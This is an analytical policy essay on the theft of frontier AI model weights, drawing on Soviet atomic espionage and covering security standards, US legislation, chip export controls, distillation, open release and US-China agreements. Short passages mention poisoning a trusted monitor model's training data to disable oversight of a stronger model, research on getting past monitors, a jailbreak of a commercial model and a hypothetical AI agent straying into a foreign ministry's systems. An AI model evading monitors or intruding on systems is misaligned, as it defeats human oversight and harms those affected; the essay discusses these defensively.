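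China also steals Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures, the organisation behind AI 2027. This shows that AI Futures still considers the theft plausible, but it is not independent evidence.

Measurable AI progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the pace predicted in the original scenario, according to AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). If that pace had held since April 2025, the theft would come about a year late, in early 2028. Forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress than the scenario did, but a year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions looked close to reality. These reviews are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how governments would respond to a theft.

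### What the atomic spies passed on

In 1941 Soviet agents in Britain began sending Moscow information about British research on a uranium bomb. The most valuable material came later from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who didn't know of each other's spying, each described implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it undergoes a runaway chain reaction. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans tested it. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied rough sketches of some parts.

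Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, learned from this information which methods the Americans had found promising. But he could not simply follow it, because Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the programme, suspected that some of it was false. Soviet scientists repeated many of the calculations and experiments, mostly without knowing that spies had already supplied the results.

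The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American one, on 29 August 1949. Its scientists had already designed a lighter and more powerful bomb, but the leadership wanted one that was known to work. The scientists tested their own design in 1951.

Estimates of the time saved differ. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that the spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without their help. Alex Wellerstein, another historian, doubts that the spies saved much time, because the programme depended above all on getting enough uranium and turning it into plutonium. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov later said this had saved about a year.

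The disagreement is about what slowed the Soviet programme. A stolen design saves no time if it is ready long before the plutonium. But knowing that the plutonium method worked may have helped the Soviet government commit early to the reactors and factories it needed.

American leaders misjudged how long they would stay ahead. In July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

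### The debate over preventive war

While the United States was the only country with the bomb, several prominent people wanted it to use or threaten force, either to keep its monopoly or to take advantage of it. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

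President Truman's government did not adopt such a policy. Many officials considered a surprise attack immoral, and it also looked unlikely to succeed. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and it knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were. In May 1949 a secret military study, the Harmon Report, found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender, and that they would not seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

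The debate over preventive war continued after the monopoly ended. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that many American officers and officials took the idea seriously in the early 1950s, when they feared losing their remaining advantage. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman publicly rejected preventive war the same day.

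In the early 1950s, the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union, and it was tempted to use that advantage while it lasted. An owner whose AGI had been stolen might feel the same temptation while it still had far more chips than the thief.

### A shorter danger or a faster arms race

Hall later explained that he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. The journalist Dave Lindorff, in *Spy for No Country* (2023), argues that Hall's spying may have prevented an American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1987), gives nuclear weapons much of the credit for the absence of war between the two superpowers. Gaddis was not defending the spies, but if he is right, any time they saved the Soviet bomb project also brought forward the stability that came from both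 sides having the bomb.

One or two more years of the American nuclear monopoly might have been more dangerous than the first four. The stockpile grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to more than 800 in 1952, so a preventive attack would have become more practical. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, might also have given the US government a reason to launch one.

John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr take the opposite view in *Venona* (1999), a history of Soviet espionage in America. They argue that the spies gave Stalin the bomb early, which made him bolder and helps explain why he approved North Korea's invasion of the South. A Soviet record of his talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung in April 1950 gives this some support, as it lists the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China among the reasons the United States might not intervene. If Haynes and Klehr are right, the Korean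 War might not have happened under a longer American monopoly, and so would not have made that monopoly more dangerous.

The Soviet test also sped up the arms race. Five months later, in January 1950, Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to continue, although the government's main scientific advisers on atomic energy had opposed a crash programme. But Stalin had begun an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, so there would almost certainly have been an arms race without the spies. They probably brought it forward by a year or two.

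The discovery of the spying did further damage. In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, exposed a spy ring in Canada, and the story became public the following February. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the scandal helped turn the American government against sharing control of atomic energy with the Soviet Union. Discovering a theft can therefore make an agreement harder to reach even when the stolen material is of little use.

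The evidence that theft hastened the arms race is stronger than the evidence that it prevented a war. The Soviet test led directly to a major decision about weapons, whereas the United States had chosen not to attack throughout its nuclear monopoly. But both effects depend on the theft having saved a significant amount of time. If the supply of uranium determined the date of the test, the theft contributed less to either outcome.

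### From bomb designs to model weights

A stolen AI model could be useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union received Fuchs's description of the bomb in mid-1945 and then needed four years to make the plutonium and test a bomb. In this respect, the design was more like an algorithmic secret than model weights, which are a finished product. In the AI 2027 scenario, China tests the stolen model, Agent-2, puts it to work and trains it further within six months.

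Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union could not build a bomb until it had enough plutonium. A state that steals an AI model but is short of chips can still run some copies at once, though not as many as the owner can. Export controls on chips would therefore limit how much the thief could do with the model more than they would delay its first use.

The owner would also find it harder to tell that the thief had succeeded. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within a week of the Soviet test, and Truman announced the explosion less than a month after it happened. Running a stolen model in an ordinary data centre leaves no such trace.

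A small Soviet arsenal could threaten to destroy cities, so it gave some protection against a rival with far more bombs. A state that stole an AGI but had only a sixteenth as many chips as the owner might get much less protection, because the owner could use its extra chips to improve its own model and defend against the copy. The state might have to keep catching up before its rival had any lasting reason to hold back, whereas the Soviet Union needed to catch up only once to become a nuclear power.

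## What one country can do: protecting developers and controlling access

The United States doesn't need any rival's consent to protect its AI developers better or to restrict who uses their models and chips. By December 2026 it had begun to do some of this. Such measures can lengthen the American lead, but several also make winning more valuable or give China more reason to attack.

### Protection against the most capable states

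Levels 4 and 5 on RAND's scale call for similar kinds of protection, but level 5 is stricter. Level 4 would be cheaper, but it protects only against routine state operations, and a state is unlikely to treat a rival's AGI as a routine target.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, has produced the most detailed plan for level 5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its more than 50 participants include AI company managers, data centre operators and chip providers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the project's first list of requirements. Together with RAND's, these requirements would change most of a developer's working arrangements.

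- **Network.** Training, research and internal use of models take place on a network with no outside connection. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* allows encrypted links between sites, but every site, even a remote office, must meet the full standard.
- **Hardware.** The weights stay encrypted except inside special hardware that can run the model without releasing them. SecurityWeek listed this in 2024 among the things that developers still needed.
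- **Buildings.** Sites follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that ordinary standards rarely deal properly with the faint signals that equipment gives off, which a spy could pick up.
- **People.** Fewer employees can reach the weights, and the company vets them more thoroughly.
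- **Suppliers.** RAND would allow only software that the developer wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

AI developers would find it hard to do without outside software. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that a leading company's code can run to billions of lines. A developer that wrote its own replacements might end up with more flaws, since far fewer people would use and test the new programs.

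The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants developers to be able to switch to security level 5 within six months of deciding to, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore begins with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare.

Data centres that only run finished models are easier to protect than those that train them, because researchers keep changing the software and bringing in new data during training. For running models, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design with strictly separated parts and one-way data links, and concludes that existing technology is good enough to build it. A country might therefore be able to guard a finished AGI before it can guard the research that leads to it. If the inference from Armstrong's model is right, this order is less helpful, because guarding the research does more to let the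 leader be careful.

Level 5 would also slow AI safety research. Much of this research involves testing new training methods, ways to get past a monitor, and other ideas on the newest model, so many people need broad access to it. Under Level 5, researchers would have to wait for approval before running an experiment or installing a tool, and they would hear less about their colleagues' results. The company might also forbid them to take large amounts of data off the closed network, in case the data revealed something about the weights, which would hamper people who study a model's inner workings.

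Whether the restrictions are worth the slower research depends on when they begin. In the invented example of two racing states, good security extended the leader's expected lead from 1.2 to 5.4 months. If strict restrictions begin two years before AGI, researchers have 29.4 months for safety work at a slower pace, instead of 25.2 months at full speed. They therefore get more done only if the restrictions slow them by less than about 14 percent. If the restrictions begin six months before AGI, the limit is about 37 percent. This favours the Task Force's plan to prepare early and switch late, although a spy could steal a lot before the switch.

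Even a closed network has to let in large amounts of training data. Developers may use a small, trusted AI to watch a more powerful one for signs of disobedience. An attacker who poisoned the small model's training data could disable this safeguard without stealing anything.

### Government help and new laws

A company pays for security that also benefits its whole country, so it is likely to buy too little. RAND found that oversight bodies introduced security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

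The US government could help directly. IFP wants the NSA and CISA to improve methods for auditing software and share them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also recommends emergency drills, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, and protecting weights before models become capable enough to need it. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance on securing AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft recommends several layers of protection and sometimes complete physical isolation.

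Federal testing of new models is voluntary, though several proposals would go further. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

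- **The American AI Security Act**, which two House members introduced in November, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, or 60 with an extension, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill leaves out structured tests and models that outsiders cannot use, so it might not have covered that attack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) shows.
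- **A Senate draft** would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- **Anthropic's own draft bill** would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that this would require a foreseeable danger in the near future, serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.

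None of these provisions sets a minimum level of protection for weights. Most of them concern models that companies release, but a foreign intelligence agency may be more interested in unreleased ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that comes closer to addressing this gap. It would revise the FRONTIER Act to require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

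Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the president is a Republican, so the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Until Congress acts, developers largely choose their own level of protection. Anthropic says its ASL-3 standard does not cover the most capable attackers, and the company can change the standard. A developer that adopted a stricter one would also take on a burden that its competitors avoided.

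A mandatory review could extend the American lead. Chinese companies can distil a model only once outsiders can use it, so a 60-day wait would delay copying by up to that long while the developer kept using the model for its own research. But the NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If it examined every powerful model before release, Beijing might conclude that American AI companies were becoming part of the military.

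### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer.

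The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce regularly uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

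Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone asked the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could also find them. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this small, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

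Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

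The order did not protect the models from theft, since the weights stayed where they were. It stopped anyone from distilling the two models while they were offline, but it also cut off paying customers and some of the people who were supposed to make the models safe. A narrower order would require a reliable way to check each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed such checks.

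The eighteen-day ban was too short to show how a lasting one would affect relations with China. But if the best AI were available only to Americans, coming second in the AI race would be worse for every other country, including American allies. A permanent ban on foreign users would therefore raise the stakes of the race even if no models were stolen. The episode also showed foreign governments that Washington could take control of access to a commercial AI within hours.

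### Subsidiaries, copying and sanctions

After the withdrawal, companies again decided for themselves which foreign customers to accept. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council pointed to reports that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not stop their subsidiaries from buying access to AI models. Google said it allowed services in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as customers did not distil its models. OpenAI allowed some Chinese-owned customers to use its services, though not in China or Hong Kong.

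The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, in which companies set up subsidiaries abroad when one country tightens its rules. It wants AI companies and their resellers to find out who ultimately owns each customer. It also wants the government to track the executives and owners of restricted companies, since they can reappear under a new company name. These checks would make access harder for ordinary companies, but an intelligence agency would probably have less trouble inventing a customer with no visible link to China.

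Other measures are meant to detect copying once a customer has access. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance. They also want AI companies and cloud providers to compare what they see, because a careful copier may look harmless to any one of them. Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages just over 1,100 exchanges per account, which might not stand out among heavy users.

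The agencies also recommend altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make those answers less useful for training. This would harm honest customers who were flagged by mistake. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95 percent of copiers but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 copiers and 999 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of those receiving worse answers would be honest customers.

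Anthropic chose a measure that is less likely to have this problem. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the company stopped users from changing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a proposal in Congress for NIST to help companies counter foreign distillation.

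The US government has also threatened to punish companies that copy American AI models. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property. He warned that covert distillation on an industrial scale could lead to sanctions or placement on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. The threat covers only copying that would "cross the line into IP theft", because distillation itself is not illegal. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators that month. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no firm commitment, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

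Zhou found that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. It may have been reluctant to damage relations with Beijing. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the government had earlier held back from blacklisting DeepSeek ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. In any case, sanctions would come after the copying. Semafor's technology editor says in *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that hardening defences works better than trying to stop software at the border.

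Technical measures against distillation probably pose less risk to stability than level 5 protection. They slow a follower that relies on copying, but it can still spy on or sabotage a secret AGI project.

### Chips

Export controls on chips limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of the controls. China cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 percent of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produced in 2026 used Chinese-made memory.

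Chinese companies found ways round the controls, mainly by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Operators of data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can cover chips that a foreign operator already owns. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

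The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of data had rented about 300 servers. If each server held eight H100s, the engineers had about three times the limit.

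A limit this high would still let a thief run a stolen model. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of at least 25 H100s, so 760 chips could hold about 30 copies, each working on many tasks at once. But training the next model takes tens of thousands of chips. A state that had stolen an AGI would probably run it on chips at home, because the operator of rented machines abroad might notice. After a theft, controls on sales and smuggling therefore probably matter more than controls on renting. The rental rule would still add to China's chip shortage, because Chinese companies that lost access abroad would need more of the chips at home.

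The new rule may already be slowing China's commercial developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its computing power abroad. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, due in November, was already late, and that a source said the restrictions could push it into 2027. (The US government now often calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) These forecasts come from unnamed people, and a developer can be late for many reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would first slow updates to existing models, while the limits on renting computing power would do more harm to the large training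 runs for new ones.

Enforcement has been uneven. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But Lau and colleagues note that by May 2026 Washington had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The rental rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to say its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had asked Congress for new powers to regulate the practice. Lawmakers from both parties want to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them.

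Critics object that chip controls worsen the rivalry they are supposed to manage. If China expects the controls to last, it has a stronger motive to build its own chip industry, and success would remove the main limit on what it could do with stolen weights. A state that cannot buy enough chips may also be more tempted to seize Taiwan's chip factories, as China did in about a third of the recent Intelligence Rising games. The prospect of stealing an AGI gives China a reason not to attack, but that reason is weaker if China lacks the chips to make much use of what it steals.

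However, Beijing seems determined to become independent in chips whatever Washington does. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Chinese officials told AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. Selling more chips might therefore do little to weaken China's drive to make its own. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the controls will have given the United States a few years, which will be more valuable if its developers use them to improve their security.

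### Publishing the weights

A developer can make stealing its weights pointless by letting everyone download them. Nobody would then have a monopoly on the model, so a rival that is behind would have little reason to attack to prevent one. The developer could also spend less on guarding that model.

But the developer also gives up control. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model and train it further, and that sophisticated users can use such models without any constraint on their behaviour. The developer cannot withdraw the model if it finds a dangerous fault, or close the account of someone who is using it to design a weapon. Criminals and terrorists would get the model at the same time as rival governments, whereas theft would probably give it to fewer people.

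Open release would not end the race either. Developers would still have unreleased models and unpublished methods that others could steal, and a country with more chips could run more copies of the same AGI. With 16 times as much computing power, the United States might keep a large advantage, which would make chips more important and controls on them more divisive. The advantage would also depend on whether someone with many chips could improve the AGI quickly. If so, the published version would soon be out of date.

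Building AGI and publishing it is hard to pay for. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, and the six largest together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars to build AGI is unlikely to give it away, so a government would probably have to fund the work.

Rescorla still considers it critical to have open models from trusted developers, because people who run a model on their own machines do not have to give a provider their data. This is a reasonable case for publishing today's less capable models, but a much weaker one for publishing an AGI that could help build weapons of mass destruction. A developer could compromise by publishing models only after it had tested them and rivals had caught up, but this would not reduce the value of stealing its newest model.

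### Security first, or reassurance at the same time?

People who worry about an AI race disagree about whether the United States should secure its developers before it tries to reassure China. Aschenbrenner would put security first. The best argument for this is that preparation takes years and a stolen model cannot be recovered. Talks with Beijing might be slow or fail, and they would not stop criminals or other governments from stealing a model in the meantime. A country with well-protected weights could also more safely be open about what its models can do. The first security improvements are unlikely to provoke an attack, since a major power would still have many other ways to interfere.

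The opposite argument is that strict security could alarm China. If isolated data centres, NSA reviews and tighter chip controls appeared at about the same time, China could not easily tell whether they were precautions or a bid for dominance. It might be most tempted to attack when it could no longer hack a project but could still bomb it. American promises might also become less credible, because once the United States had secure models that were far ahead, it would need little from China and could break its word with fewer consequences.

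The earlier example shows what reassurance might add. With good security (q = 0.1), the follower expected only 5 from waiting and 10 from attacking, so it attacked. Now suppose the winner credibly promises the loser benefits worth 6 if no theft occurs, such as access to new medicines and a guarantee against coercion. Waiting is then worth

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4,

and the follower no longer attacks. The leader keeps its expected lead of 5.4 months. If the promise costs the winner 6, the gain from winning also falls, from 90 to about 79. But if the follower thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will keep its word, the promise has to be worth more than 11 to have the same effect.

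These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the answer depends on the level of security. Developers have good reason to reach level 3, and then level 4, without waiting for talks, because criminals and routine espionage already threaten them. Level 5 is different because it could take away most of a rival's covert options. It also takes years to prepare, and the United States should use that time to reassure rivals before the switch, because the Task Force's planned six-month switch could itself be dangerous. If China learned that the switch had begun, it would know roughly how long it had left to steal or sabotage an American AGI.

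## What rival states can agree on

An American promise would reassure China only if China could check that the United States was keeping it. The evidence would have to come from inside the data centres that American developers are trying to secure against outsiders. Arms control negotiators have long faced the same conflict between verification and secrecy, and it has often prevented an agreement.

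### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals pay for arms races when both would save money by agreeing to limits. They attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security, an explanation that Katzke and Futerman apply to AI. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. If no form of monitoring meets both conditions, the arms race continues.

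One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors searching for banned weapons visited sites that belonged to Saddam Hussein's security forces. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those forces. Even a government with no banned weapons would have had reason to keep such inspectors out.

An inspector who checks what an AI data centre is training could also learn the developer's methods, how it guards the model's weights and where the cooling equipment is. That information might help a rival steal the model or destroy the building.

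Other work by Vaynman, with Tristan Volpe, suggests that the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors don't need to see as much when military uses are easy to tell from civilian ones, and they come across fewer unrelated secrets when the technology isn't built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement on AI in general is unlikely to work, but that one limited to superintelligence projects is more promising. Such projects would need the largest data centres, and nobody depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. States could also run their military AI in separate buildings, which inspectors would have no reason to enter.

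Rival states may find it hard to verify an agreement that bans work on superintelligence but allows commercial AI. The companies closest to AGI also sell chatbots and programming tools, and a model trained for customers can speed up the research that leads to superintelligence. An inspector might have to look closely at a company's ordinary business to find out whether it was also building a more dangerous system.

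### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the inspections would not have to be perfect, because both countries would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. Racing alone could provoke a war, end in a loss of control, or give a few people enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy. They give these illustrative payoffs to a state that has to choose:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
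|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The state does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by cheating whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help.

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the state should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even crude monitoring might give the state enough confidence to hold back.

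But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12 and mutual restraint still 10, the state would want to race even if it knew its rival was holding back. A government might well see its choice that way if it expected to control superintelligence and dominate the world with it.

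In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence first, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it races, although it would rather nobody did. Monitoring that cut the 20 percent chance to below 10 percent would change its decision.

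### Warning each other about incidents

Rivals can agree to tell each other about accidents without limiting their work or admitting inspectors. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war.

Washington and Beijing have reached a vaguer understanding about AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. They held the first session in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange by November.

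The two accounts differed mainly in tone. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump also said the agreement would not let China see American work. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

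Neither the United States nor China explained how their communication channel for AI incidents would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no start date, and that nobody had defined which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

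Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

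The November meeting produced a statement of intent and an unwritten principle, and neither covers how to use the incident channel. A separate agreement to prevent accidents between the two militaries was also moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Vague wording can help two governments announce an agreement but cause trouble later. In May both governments endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and found that the governments meant different things by it. If they also differed over what counts as a serious incident, one could think that the other had broken the agreement.

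A working channel would also depend on AI companies, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese ministry's computer systems, the US government would need to hear from the developer within hours, and ensuring such fast reporting would probably require a law.

In its first warning, a government could name the affected network, give the time of the intrusion and say whether the developer had stopped the agent, without describing the model. But the victim would also want to know which software flaw the agent had used, and the sender's intelligence agencies might want to keep using that flaw. A government that withheld such details to protect a model the developer had not disclosed could also look as if it were covering up an attack.

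A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff on both sides regularly used it for minor incidents, so that their first call did not come during a crisis.

### Sharing safety and security knowledge

Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country has an interest in the other's models being safe, since a model that escaped in one could harm the other. There is a nuclear precedent. In 1962 a senior Pentagon official publicly described the coded locks that the United States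 was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

A state that helps a rival make its AI safer may also make that AI more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider whether joint work could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They find that research on verifying agreements and on shared procedures may be among the areas more suitable for cooperation.

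Knowledge that helps a rival control its models can also help it improve them. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on training language models from human feedback, and the same technique later made chatbots commercially useful. Sharing the questions used to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon is also risky, because the questions may reveal which knowledge is dangerous, and a developer that knows them in advance can train its model to conceal the ability. Rival states could more safely share how they design a test and what result should stop a release, while keeping the questions secret.

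Government institutes that study AI safety would be natural places for such exchanges, because their staff know the subject and do not sell models. The United States launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, but the network did not include China. Allied institutes may already share results they would not want Beijing to see, so a separate, narrower arrangement with China would probably be easier than admitting it to the network.

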